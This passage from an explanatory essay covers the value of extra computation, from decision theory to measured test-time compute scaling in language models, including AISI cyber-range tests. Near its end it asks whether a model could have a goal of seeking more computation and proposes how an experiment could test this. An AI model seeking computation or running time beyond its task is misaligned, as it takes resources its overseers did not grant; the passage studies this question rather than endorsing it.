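where μ(s) is the prior probability of state s, q(y|s, θ) is the probability of signal y in that state, and u is the utility of d(y, θ), the best action after signal y. Raising θ slightly above zero shifts the agent's action a little. But the agent was already taking its best action, and near the top of a smooth hill a small step hardly changes the height. Raising θ also makes some signals more likely and others less likely. At θ = 0, however, the agent takes the same action after every signal, so it doesn't matter which one arrives. V therefore starts out flat. Since free information never lowers expected utility, V must bend upwards somewhere if the information is ever to be worth anything.

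The argument depends on two conditions. One is that a small change in the agent's beliefs must not abruptly change its best action. The engineer at even odds violates this condition because she is indifferent between the pumps, so the slightest evidence determines which one she chooses. Raising the reliability of a single reading from 50% to 51% is already worth $10 to her. A single reading is worth nothing to the engineer who is 95% sure until its reliability exceeds 95%.

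The other condition is that information must not arrive too quickly as θ rises from zero. Suppose a computation has probability θ of revealing the truth for certain and otherwise yields nothing. However small θ is, an answer would settle the question for the agent, so the gain is proportional to θ from the start. If the engineer is 95% sure, perfect information is worth $50 to her, and a 1% chance of a conclusive answer is worth 50 cents. A search for a proof or a counterexample can therefore be useful from its first step, even when the first few pieces of statistical evidence would be worthless.

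Counting observations can violate this condition too. With normally distributed errors, n observations are as informative as one observation whose signal is √n times as strong, and √n rises infinitely steeply at zero. Chade and Schlee point out that several economic models with steadily falling gains rely on this. But they also found a decision in which the gains from such observations rise without end. An agent chooses the size a of a bet, which brings a utility of 2a in one state and 2a − a² in the other. If the states are equally likely and the agent makes n observations, each with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two states, its expected utility is

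1.5 + 0.5 × eⁿ

Each observation is then worth about 2.7 times as much as the one before, because an agent that becomes more confident of the favourable state can place ever larger bets. This is possible only because the utility of a bet has no upper limit. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) also gives conditions under which the marginal value of information rises throughout.

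### Buying a lot or nothing

In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) worked out how the marginal value of information changes as an agent gathers more of it, in a case with two possible states of the world and two possible actions. The agent watches a quantity that drifts up or down amid random noise, and the longer it watches, the more it learns about the direction of the drift. The marginal value of watching starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. But if the agent starts out exactly indifferent between the two actions, even a brief look is valuable.

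As the price of information rises, such an agent at first buys less and then abruptly stops. It never buys a very small amount, because the first units cost more than they are worth and only the later ones make up the loss. Keppo and colleagues calculate that the minimum an agent spends if it buys any information averages more than 2.5% of the stakes. The engineer follows the same pattern when she must fix the number of readings in advance. She takes five at any price between $3.84 and $6.10 per reading, and none at a higher price. Just below $6.10, she spends about $30, or 3% of her stakes.

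Rising gains also affect how an agent should divide its attention. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) studied an agent that has a fixed number of measurements to find the best of several options. They found that when there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally.

Suppose a firm has 100 designs that look equally promising, but whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of one unit. It can run 100 tests, each with a typical error of about 3.2 units. If it tests every design once and picks the one with the best result, that design will be about 0.76 units better than average. If it instead chooses ten designs at random, tests each ten times and ignores the other 90, the best performer will be about 1.09 units better than average. Testing every design once does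 worse because a single test is so noisy that even a very high result is mostly luck.

Frazier and Powell also proved that the gains fall once the agent has measured every option often enough. Before that point, a rule that always chooses the measurement with the largest immediate gain can perform badly. Powell's web page *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient* describes their remedy of choosing the measurements with the highest average gain per measurement. For the engineer, the fourth column of the table shows that a batch of five is worth $6.10 a reading. Since a reading costs $5, she should take all five.

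### Does the rise depend on how we measure information?

In the squared-error example, the gain was θ². If we measured the amount of information by x = θ² instead, the gain would be x, and the marginal gain would no longer rise. But if each unit of θ costs the same, the cost in the new units is proportional to √x, which climbs steeply at first, so a small purchase still loses money. Chade and Schlee prove that, in general, if the net gain dips and then rises, no relabelling of the amounts can remove the dip.

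Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, makes a more substantial change. He measures information by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs, for example by the average fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. He also assumes that, for any given amount, the agent gets the most useful information available. The marginal value of information then never rises, and the first small amount always has positive value.

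His proof relies on mixing. Suppose one source of information is the most valuable of those that provide a small amount, and another is the most valuable of those that provide a large amount. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them gets, on average, an amount and a value halfway between theirs. The best source of that intermediate amount must be at least as valuable, so the curve cannot fall below the straight line between the two points. The engineer could do the same if she had many similar jobs. One reading on every job would gain her nothing, but five readings on every fifth job, which also average one per job, would gain her $6.10 per job.

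The result depends heavily on whether the agent can choose what it learns. Whitmeyer also considers the opposite case, in which the agent always gets the least useful information of a given amount. In that case, if there are finitely many states and actions, a small enough amount of information is worthless from almost any starting belief.

An agent that thinks is usually somewhere between these extremes. It can choose which simulation to run, but it must spend a fixed amount of computation on each run. Even with mixing, the engineer's demand isn't smooth, because she should run the batch on every job at $5 a reading and on none at $7. To mix well, she must also already know that a batch of five is worth running, which she can't learn by examining one reading at a time.

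### Rules that look one step ahead

Many practical systems judge each computation as if it were the last. This works perfectly when gains diminish and each step uses at least as many resources as the one before, because once a step isn't worth taking, no later step will be.

Both conditions are necessary. If the bidding company in Matheson's example had to pay $1,000 instead of $400 to set up its analysis, the first sample would cost $1,350, including set-up, and bring in only $1,150. A company that looked only one step ahead would not start. Yet three samples would bring in $2,270 for $2,050, a profit of $220, because the company pays for set-up only once.

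In the tornado problem of Callaway and colleagues, the gains from successive simulations rise before they fall. Failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20 times as much as an evacuation, so the manager should evacuate any city whose risk exceeds 5%. Her initial estimate is 10%. One reassuring simulation lowers it to exactly 5%, which leaves her indifferent, so a single simulation has no value. Two reassuring simulations lower it to 3.3%, and she can choose not to evacuate. Measured in units of the cost of an evacuation, the gains from the first four simulations are 0, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.07. If each simulation cost 0.05, a manager who considered only the gain from the next simulation would run none and evacuate the city.

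The one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. When it continues, the next computation is worth its cost on its own, and the option of continuing afterwards can only add to that value. An agent can be certain that it should stop only when perfect information is worth no more than the cheapest computation costs. At $5 a reading, the engineer reaches that point when she is 99.5% sure.

Callaway and colleagues measured the loss in three sets of simulated problems by comparing the one-step rule with their trained program. In one set, the agent had to answer a yes-or-no question after at most 29 observations. If it starts with no idea which answer the observations will favour, the second observation has no value on its own, for the same reason as the engineer's second reading at even odds. The one-step rule therefore stops after the first. The trained program scored between 6.8% and 35.8%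 higher than the one-step rule at every penalty per observation for which the best policy made more than one observation. The best policy's lead over the one-step rule must be at least as large.

In another set of problems, the agent had two to five options with unknown success rates and could simulate them before choosing. The average scores, after subtracting the penalty for computation, were as follows.

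| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.660 |
| Trained program | 0.654 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 |
| Always simulate as much as possible | 0.20 |

An agent that chose at random without any simulation would score 0.50, so the one-step rule achieved less than two thirds of the improvement that thinking could bring. Thinking as long as possible was much worse than not thinking at all, because some of the problems imposed a large penalty for each simulation. At penalties of 0.03 or more per simulation, the trained program was no longer clearly better than the one-step rule.

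In the remaining set of problems, the agent planned a sequence of moves through a branching tree and could uncover the reward at any point in the tree for a penalty. The trained program earned 0.392 per move, compared with 0.307 for the one-step rule. The gap was widest when the penalty was small, and it grew as the trees became taller. This fits the theory, since a small penalty allows a long run of computations that are useful only in combination.

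### Plans that improve in jumps

Planning programs for robots often improve their plans unevenly. Suppose a warehouse robot finds a 50-metre path to the left of a row of shelves, then shortens it to 45 metres, 43 and 42.5. The gains are shrinking, and a program that extrapolated from them would stop. But if it kept searching, it might find a 30-metre path through a gap on the right of the shelves. *Stop! Planner Time* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2024) cites this kind of switch to a different type of route as one reason why plan quality in real planning programs rarely shows smoothly diminishing returns.

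Budd and colleagues tested their own method on two simulated tasks, driving round a racetrack and steering towards sunken treasure. The planner could run for up to 20 steps. Each step evaluated 5,000 possible situations in the racetrack task and 500 in the treasure task. In almost all cases the planner needed more than one step to produce a plan of its own. An agent that judged the next step by the progress of the last would therefore see no improvement after the first step and stop. Budd and colleagues gave this as one reason for leaving such an agent out of their comparison, so their experiments do not show how much worse it would have done.

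To solve this, they trained an agent on many examples of how the planner's results develop over time. It learned to plan for longer when planning required fewer resources. They also measured the quality of the current plan after every step, which gave accurate estimates but increased the resources needed for planning by 50% to 100%. The agent that used these measurements learned to stop very early in the treasure hunt, because checking its progress made further planning use too many resources.

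The one-step rule can still work well for an agent that makes many decisions in a row. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues used it in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* to decide, before each move, whether a simulated agent should plan further or act. They acknowledge that the rule overlooks later opportunities to improve the plan, but report that their programs performed well anyway. If the agent stopped planning too early before one move, it could resume before the next. The engineer and the emergency manager each make only one decision, so they have no later chance to resume.

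## What do measurements of AI systems show about extra thinking?

The gains in the examples so far came from formulas, but researchers can measure the gains from extra computation in language models. These AI systems write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. *Test-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses to answer, and researchers usually count it in tokens. They vary the number of tokens a model can use and compare its scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems.

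A curve of scores against tokens shows the gain from extra thinking but not its cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that thinking made up a median of about 95% of the cost of running a reasoning model. The same thinking can also vary in price. Running Qwen3.5 through one set of science questions cost $4.89 on a cloud service but $0.19 on the researchers' own machine, assuming they kept it busy. The gain was the same in both cases, but a user who pays the lower price has reason to let the model think for longer.

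### From one thinking level to the next

Developers often offer a model at several thinking levels, such as low, medium, high and extra high. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models in 35 combinations of model and level. Its 820 problems require several kinds of reasoning at once but little specialist knowledge. The weakest and strongest systems are about three units apart on its ability scale. Six models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 units from low to high, which is comparable to the gap between two different leading models. The gain almost vanished at the top of the range, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro improved by only 0.012 units between high and extra high, well within the margin of error.

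The gains also depended on the type of problem. On spatial problems, going from low to medium added 0.42 units on average, and going from medium to high added only about 0.12. On logical problems, the gains were more even, at 0.31 and 0.26. On problems that consist mainly of following constraints, the first step added 0.17 and the second added slightly more, 0.21.

Thinking levels are only labels, however, and a higher level may use two or six times as many tokens as the one below it. Wani and colleagues recorded both accuracy and tokens. Their efficiency score for each step up in level is the change in accuracy divided by the factor by which tokens grew, so dividing the change in accuracy by the score gives that factor.

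| Model and change of level | Benchmark | Growth in tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 2.3 times | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 5.9 times | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.3 times | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 1.7 times | +1.3 |
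| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 1.7 times | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.6 times | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | GPQA Diamond | 2.7 times | −1.7 |

GPT-5.2 used almost six times as many tokens on the general knowledge questions and gained 1.5 points. Wani and colleagues found that thinking helps most on tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as mathematics and programming, and least on tasks that mainly require recall. Thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned, just as Matheson's company could not find out the actual cost of the work by analysing its own model of it.

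### When the answer gets worse

Accuracy fell slightly in two rows of the table. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a fall of 1.7 points is only three or four answers and may be due to chance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has stronger evidence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model could submit answers repeatedly until it reached a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. In one version of the experiment, models were told only that their answer had been saved, not whether it was correct.

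The main curves count a problem as solved once any submission is correct, so they can never fall. When the researchers scored each run by its first or last submission instead, success rates dropped on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of difficult medical questions, because the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software, because the models kept a correct repair once they had one.

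Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report a similar decline in mathematics. They made two models think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish. One model's accuracy on 60 competition problems rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. In a second set of problems, accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on the easiest problems and about 8,000 on the hardest. The exact percentages for the 60 problems need caution, because if the model answered each problem once, its accuracy would have to be a multiple of about 1.7 points, and these percentages are not.

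Some apparent declines come from technical failures rather than from extra thinking. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts at the extra high level returned empty or incomplete answers for technical reasons. The extra high level scored slightly below the high level when those attempts were counted as mistakes, but above it when they were left out.

Real declines in accuracy from extra thinking are consistent with Good's theorem that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then rechecks every answer. The recheck overturns 20% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, so the model loses 16 right answers, gains 6, and drops to 70%. An ideal reasoner that knew these error rates would see that a changed answer is more likely to be a mistake than a correction, so it would keep its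 first answers and stay at 80%. Good's proof assumes that the agent can weigh new information correctly in this way, but a language model may misjudge its rechecks and act on a bad one.

The same recheck would help on harder questions. A model that started with 40 right answers out of 100 would lose 8 and gain 18, ending with 50. With these error rates, repeated rechecking moves accuracy towards 60%, whether it starts above or below that level. This would explain why extra thinking starts to lower accuracy sooner on easy problems than on hard ones, as Zhou and colleagues report.

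### Many attempts at the same problem

Instead of reasoning for longer, a model can make many separate attempts at a problem. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average of this chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly when some problems are much harder than others. For example, a benchmark might contain two problems, A, which the model solves in 50% of attempts, and B, which it solves in 1%.

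| Attempts at each problem | Chance that A remains unsolved | Chance that B remains unsolved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 95.1% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 45.3% |
| 50 | almost 0 | 60.5% | 30.3% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 36.6% | 18.3% |
| 500 | almost 0 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The second to fifth attempts lower the average by 25 points, mostly because the model solves A. The next five lower it by only 4 points, because by then the model has almost certainly solved A, and it rarely solves B. After that, the average falls at the rate set by B, halving about every 69 attempts. With only two problems, the decline therefore eventually becomes exponential again. A real benchmark may also contain problems that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, or once in 100,000. As the model solves each group, a harder one determines how fast the average falls. If there are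 enough of these hard problems, the average follows a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues, who proved this, also used the spread of success rates to predict how the average would continue to fall. On artificial data, their method needed between 100 and 10,000 times less computation than fitting a line to the curve. But any such forecast depends on an assumption about the hardest problems. If a model solves one problem once in 500 attempts and another once in 5,000, it will usually solve neither in 16 attempts at each. After 1,000 attempts at each, the first has a 14% chance of remaining unsolved and the second an 82% chance.

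Testing more problems doesn't remove this uncertainty. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that different mixtures of easy and hard problems can produce exactly the same results over a fixed number of attempts and then diverge. They examined four sets of published results with 10,000 attempts per problem and asked what an evaluator could have concluded from only 16. The highest failure rate after 1,000 attempts that fit the data was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to about 3% for the two sets from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Extending a power law beyond the measured number of attempts is therefore an assumption, though a test with more attempts per problem can check it.

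### Choosing one answer

So far, a problem has counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This is reasonable when something can check the answers, such as a test suite for a computer program. Otherwise the user has to choose one answer, and a common method is to take the one the model gives most often.

Choosing the most common answer can fail however many attempts the model makes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Over thousands of attempts, the wrong answer will almost certainly be the most common, so the chance of choosing the right one falls from 30% with a single attempt towards zero. If the right answer still appeared 30% of the time but no single wrong answer appeared more than 10% of the time, the right answer would almost certainly be the most common over as many attempts.

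*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes published attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, at 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The model's most common answer was right on 45% of the problems, a share the paper calls the modal ceiling. Accuracy reached this level after about 64 attempts and barely improved afterwards. At least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, so on about 43% of them the model produced a correct answer that was not its most common one.

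Bay and Yearick found that separate attempts at the same problem were almost independent, with a correlation in success of about 0.0007. The limit comes from the model's tendency to favour certain wrong answers, which every attempt shares. The engineer in the earlier example would face the same difficulty if her diagnostic program contained a wrong map of the plant.

Using several different models may help, but only as far as their mistakes differ. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

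n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine AI models that judged other models' answers, in which the average correlation was 0.39. The nine were therefore worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with equally similar errors could never raise that above 2.6.

By the same formula, an evaluator can learn only so much about a model's average score by repeating the same problems. Attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are easier than others, and the correlation was between 0.4 and 0.6 in the data that Bay and Yearick examined. As a result, 10,000 attempts at a problem gave about as much information about the average as two independent observations, so the evaluator would do better to add problems. This limit does not apply to the model's chance of eventually solving a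 given problem.

A better way of choosing among answers can raise accuracy above the modal ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues report that, in a small pilot, having a language model choose among the submitted answers recovered much of the lost accuracy on some benchmarks.

### Long tasks reward larger budgets

The gains have lasted longest on tasks in which a model works as an agent, running commands and responding to the results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a computer security task. Older models often stopped improving early, but each doubling of the token budget raised newer models' success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

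When each doubling of the token budget adds the same gain, each additional token adds less. If every doubling raises the success rate by five percentage points, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens per attempt uses up to 20 million extra tokens for each additional success. Going from 32 million to 64 million uses up to 640 million. AISI found that the average cost of a success first fell as the budget rose, because very short attempts rarely succeeded, and then rose again as models used tokens on attempts that were already bound to fail. Larger budgets were still producing more successes at the point where a cost-conscious user would have stopped.

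McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budget for each of their five benchmarks with a much larger one. Because some comparisons cover a much wider range than others, the last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual and largest budget, in tokens | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
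| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench shows almost no change in the third column only because its usual budget was already close to the maximum. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times as many tokens made hardly any difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models.

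Feedback explains part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points without it. An agent that runs a program or tests an attack also gets feedback. This feedback is new evidence, so the agent's gains can exceed the value of perfect computation, which is the limit for pure reasoning.

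On long tasks, too, the gain from extra tokens can rise before it falls. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so if only completion counts, the first 10 million alone achieved nothing. Across 289 software and security tasks, the fewest tokens with which any model succeeded grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2 with each doubling of the time a skilled person would need. A benchmark with tasks of many lengths can therefore have a smooth curve even if each task has a threshold, because each increase in the budget lets models complete a few more tasks.

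With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models in the study could complete security tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time. Raising the budget 20-fold, to 50 million tokens, increased that length about sevenfold, to about 14 hours.

Because of these thresholds, dividing a budget among several attempts can waste it, as it did for the firm that tested each of its 100 designs once. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, at the largest budget, the ten short attempts had a success rate of 61%, compared with 42% for the long attempt. On FrontierMath, the short attempts did better only when the total reached 9 to 10 million tokens, and three of the newest models still did better with a single long attempt.

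In an earlier comparison of seven models on the same kind of network attack, AISI saw no sign that the gains were ending, and increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. When McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on the network attack, two had stopped improving before the largest budget. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older of the two, apparently lacked the ability to get further, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack and had little room to improve.

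The budgets have kept growing. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in tests AISI published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a more heavily protected simulated network in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 10 million tokens would have ended that run about a seventh of the way through. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The still older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

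Even in computer security, a larger budget doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares a benchmark of attacks, Cybench, with one of defensive investigations, BOTS v1. On Cybench, success rose as the models spent more. On BOTS v1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some other models, and spending more didn't meaningfully improve results.

### Do models stop when thinking stops paying?

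Patel and colleagues found that almost every model they tested used more tokens on harder problems. A model that does this can still think for too long, because a problem can be so hard that further thinking is useless.

Experiments by McFadyen and colleagues show what happens when a model has to continue after it runs out of ideas. In the version without feedback, the model could not end the run itself, and after each submission it was prompted to improve its answer or try a different approach. A separate program ended the run if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. This happened in 92% to 100% of runs on four of the benchmarks and in 66% on Terminal-Bench. The other runs used up all their tokens. In most runs, therefore, the model ran out of new answers long before it ran out of tokens. The experiment can't show whether the models would have stopped on their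 own, because they were instructed to continue.

Developers can also train a model to take the cost of thinking into account. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training method on the value of computation. For each question, the model wrote four lines of reasoning, and each one received a score of

increase in the log probability of the correct answer − price per token × number of tokens

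The first term measures how much the reasoning helped, and the second penalizes the computation it used, so the score is a version of the net gain. The researchers kept the lines of reasoning that scored above the average for that question, trained the model on them and repeated the process five times.

They compared the result with an existing method, STaR, which rewards correct answers but does not charge for tokens.

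| Model | Training method | Accuracy | Average tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With a price per token | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With a price per token | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens. The smaller model's reasoning was also about 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, a larger difference than STaR produced. These were small models answering short questions, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works for 15 hours. The training also teaches a model to respond to whatever token price the developer chooses. If that price is lower than the real cost of the tokens, the model will learn to think for too long.

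We can't tell from these curves whether a model has a goal that would lead it to seek more computation. Every benchmark has a highest possible score, so its curve must eventually flatten, whatever the model's goals are. Suppose two programs are equally good at repairing software. One has no further use for computation once its repair passes the tests, while the other would keep improving the software indefinitely if allowed to. If the evaluator ends each run at the first successful repair, the two programs will produce the same curve.

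A rising curve is equally uninformative about goals, because a model can get better results when an evaluator gives it more tokens without ever seeking any for itself. McFadyen and colleagues set every budget themselves and did not measure whether a model tried to obtain more running time or hardware. To test this, an experiment would have to let the model decide when to stop, penalize it for continuing, and offer it more computation than the task requires.

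## How much more thinking do very high stakes justify?

The *stakes* of a decision are the difference in utility between the right choice and the wrong one. If a computation raises the chance of the right choice by Δq, and the stakes are S, its gross gain is S × Δq. When gains fall steadily, an agent that pays c per computation should therefore continue as long as

Δq > c / S

Price and stakes affect the stopping point only through their ratio, so raising the stakes postpones it just as lowering the price does. But if the stakes are finite and Δq shrinks to zero, the agent still stops eventually.

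The stakes of a decision can be low even when its subject is important. A surgeon choosing between two equally good scalpels gains little from thinking about it, although a life depends on the operation. By contrast, Moscarini and Smith cite safety tests of new aircraft and the last phase of drug trials as cases where one more test costs very little compared with the stakes.

### From a thousand dollars to a trillion

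The engineer in the earlier example pays $5 for each reading, and each reading identifies the failed pump 80% of the time. If she starts from even odds and fixes the number of readings in advance, her best plans are as follows.

| Value of the right repair | Best number of readings | Cost of readings | Chance of the wrong repair | Expected loss from the wrong repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9 | $45 | 1 in 51 | $20 |
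| $1 million | 37 | $185 | 1 in 47,000 | $21 |
| $1 billion | 67 | $335 | 1 in 50 million | $20 |
| $1 trillion | 97 | $485 | 1 in 48 billion | $21 |

Each thousandfold rise in the stakes adds about 30 readings. Each reading multiplies the chance of a mistake by roughly 0.8, and 31 such reductions would leave about a thousandth of the original chance. The square root in Moscarini and Smith's formula accounts for the small difference between 30 and 31.

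The expected loss in the last column hardly changes. The engineer stops when the next two readings are together worth less than $10, and each later pair is worth less than two thirds as much as the pair before it. All the readings she skips are therefore together worth only about $20, whatever the stakes.

Higher stakes can also make her start thinking. If she is already 95% sure that pump A has failed, she should take no readings when the right repair is worth less than about $820, and five when it is worth slightly more.

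### When failures fade slowly

Higher stakes justify far more computation if the chance of failure falls as a power law. Suppose that after n computations it is n^(−a). The expected loss from failure plus the cost of computing is

S × n^(−a) + c × n

This sum is smallest when one more computation saves exactly what it costs, which gives

n = (a × S / c)^(1/(1+a))

The stopping point grows in proportion to S^(1/(1+a)). With a = 2, a millionfold rise in the stakes justifies 100 times as much computation. With a = 0.5 it justifies 10,000 times as much, and with a = 0.1 about 285,000 times. The slower the failure rate falls, the closer the justified computation comes to growing in proportion to the stakes.

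At $5 per computation and a = 0.5, an agent with $1,000 at stake should stop after about 22 computations. With $1 billion at stake, it should stop after about 215,000. Those computations cost $1.1 million and still leave a 0.2% chance of failure, which is an expected loss of $2.2 million. With the same $1 billion at stake, the engineer spends $335 and has an expected loss of $20.

An agent that doesn't know whether the marginal value of its computation falls exponentially or as a power law can therefore think far too much or far too little. Its first 20 computations may not be enough to tell, since the two curves can look similar over a short range.

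### When delay puts the stakes at risk

In these examples the price of a computation stayed the same as the stakes rose. The price of delay often rises with them. Suppose the engineer's readings are free but take a minute each, and in every minute there is a 0.5% chance that the plant shuts down and the repair becomes worthless. With n readings she expects to gain

S × P(n) × 0.995ⁿ

where P(n) is her accuracy. Since S multiplies the whole expression, it has no effect on the best n. She should take nine readings whether the repair is worth $1,000 or $1 billion. If the chance of a shutdown were 2% per minute, she should take only five.

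*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, in which every moment of delay adds to the harm, from a deadline, before which delay does little or no harm. An agent with a firm deadline and free computation should think until the deadline, whatever the stakes, as long as thinking can still change its choice. If it doesn't know when the deadline is, each minute of thinking risks missing it, and the agent is in the engineer's position.

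Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, studied this with Protos, the medical program in the earlier ventilator example. They expressed the harm of delay in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of immediate, painless death. To measure this harm, they asked what risk of such a death a person would accept in exchange for an instant cure instead of treatment at a given time.

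In one case, a patient suddenly has very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause is either heart failure, which doctors treat by removing fluid, or a loss of blood volume, which they treat by adding it. Either treatment endangers the life of a patient who needs the other. In the standard version of the case, treatment for heart failure loses about 0.1% of its value per second. Protos computed for 115 seconds, until it had proved that treating for heart failure was better.

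When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, the program raised the rate of loss to 0.8% per second. It then chose the same treatment after 30 seconds, without waiting for proof. At the higher rate, 115 seconds of computation would have destroyed 60% of the treatment's value, compared with 21% for 30 seconds. The faster rate of loss shortened the computation, but doubling the value of every outcome would not have, because the value lost each second would have doubled too.

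A breathing problem gave a similar result. Protos reasoned for 20 seconds in the more urgent version and 40 in the less urgent one, and recommended against the invasive treatment both times. But greater urgency did not always mean less computation. As a treatment loses value, the patient must be more likely to need it before it is worth giving. In some cases this threshold rose along with the program's estimates, so the decision took longer. Because Protos looked only one step ahead, it sometimes kept judging another step of reasoning worthwhile while the patient's expected outcome got worse.

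### More time with the wrong approach

High stakes don't justify further thinking that can't change the choice, because when Δq is zero, the gain is zero at any stakes. Suppose the engineer's program has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a wrong map of the plant, as in the earlier example, so that more readings would only make her surer of the wrong answer. At stakes of $1,000, this possibility costs her a tenth of a cent on average, and she can ignore it. At $1 billion it costs $1,000, about 50 times the expected loss from unlucky readings. After 67 readings, she should therefore check the map instead of running the program again, if the check costs less than $1,000.

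People's mistakes may persist at high stakes for a similar reason. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi puzzles that people often get wrong. They randomly assigned each student a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

The students took 39% longer on average when the bonus was a hundred times larger. The table shows the results for the five types of puzzle with right or wrong answers.

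| Puzzle | Average time, small and large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 157 and 213 seconds | 38% | 48% |
| Judging a risk from percentages | 303 and 445 seconds | 11% | 8% |
| Judging a risk from counts of people | 369 and 560 seconds | 25% | 33% |
| Testing a rule about abstract cards | 175 and 227 seconds | 19% | 14% |
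| Testing a rule about drinking ages | 106 and 135 seconds | 59% | 62% |

Only the ten-point improvement in the first row was statistically significant. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, which influenced their estimates as much with the large bonus as with the small one. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the puzzles about percentages and abstract cards, but gains of up to 14 to 18 points remained possible on the other three types.

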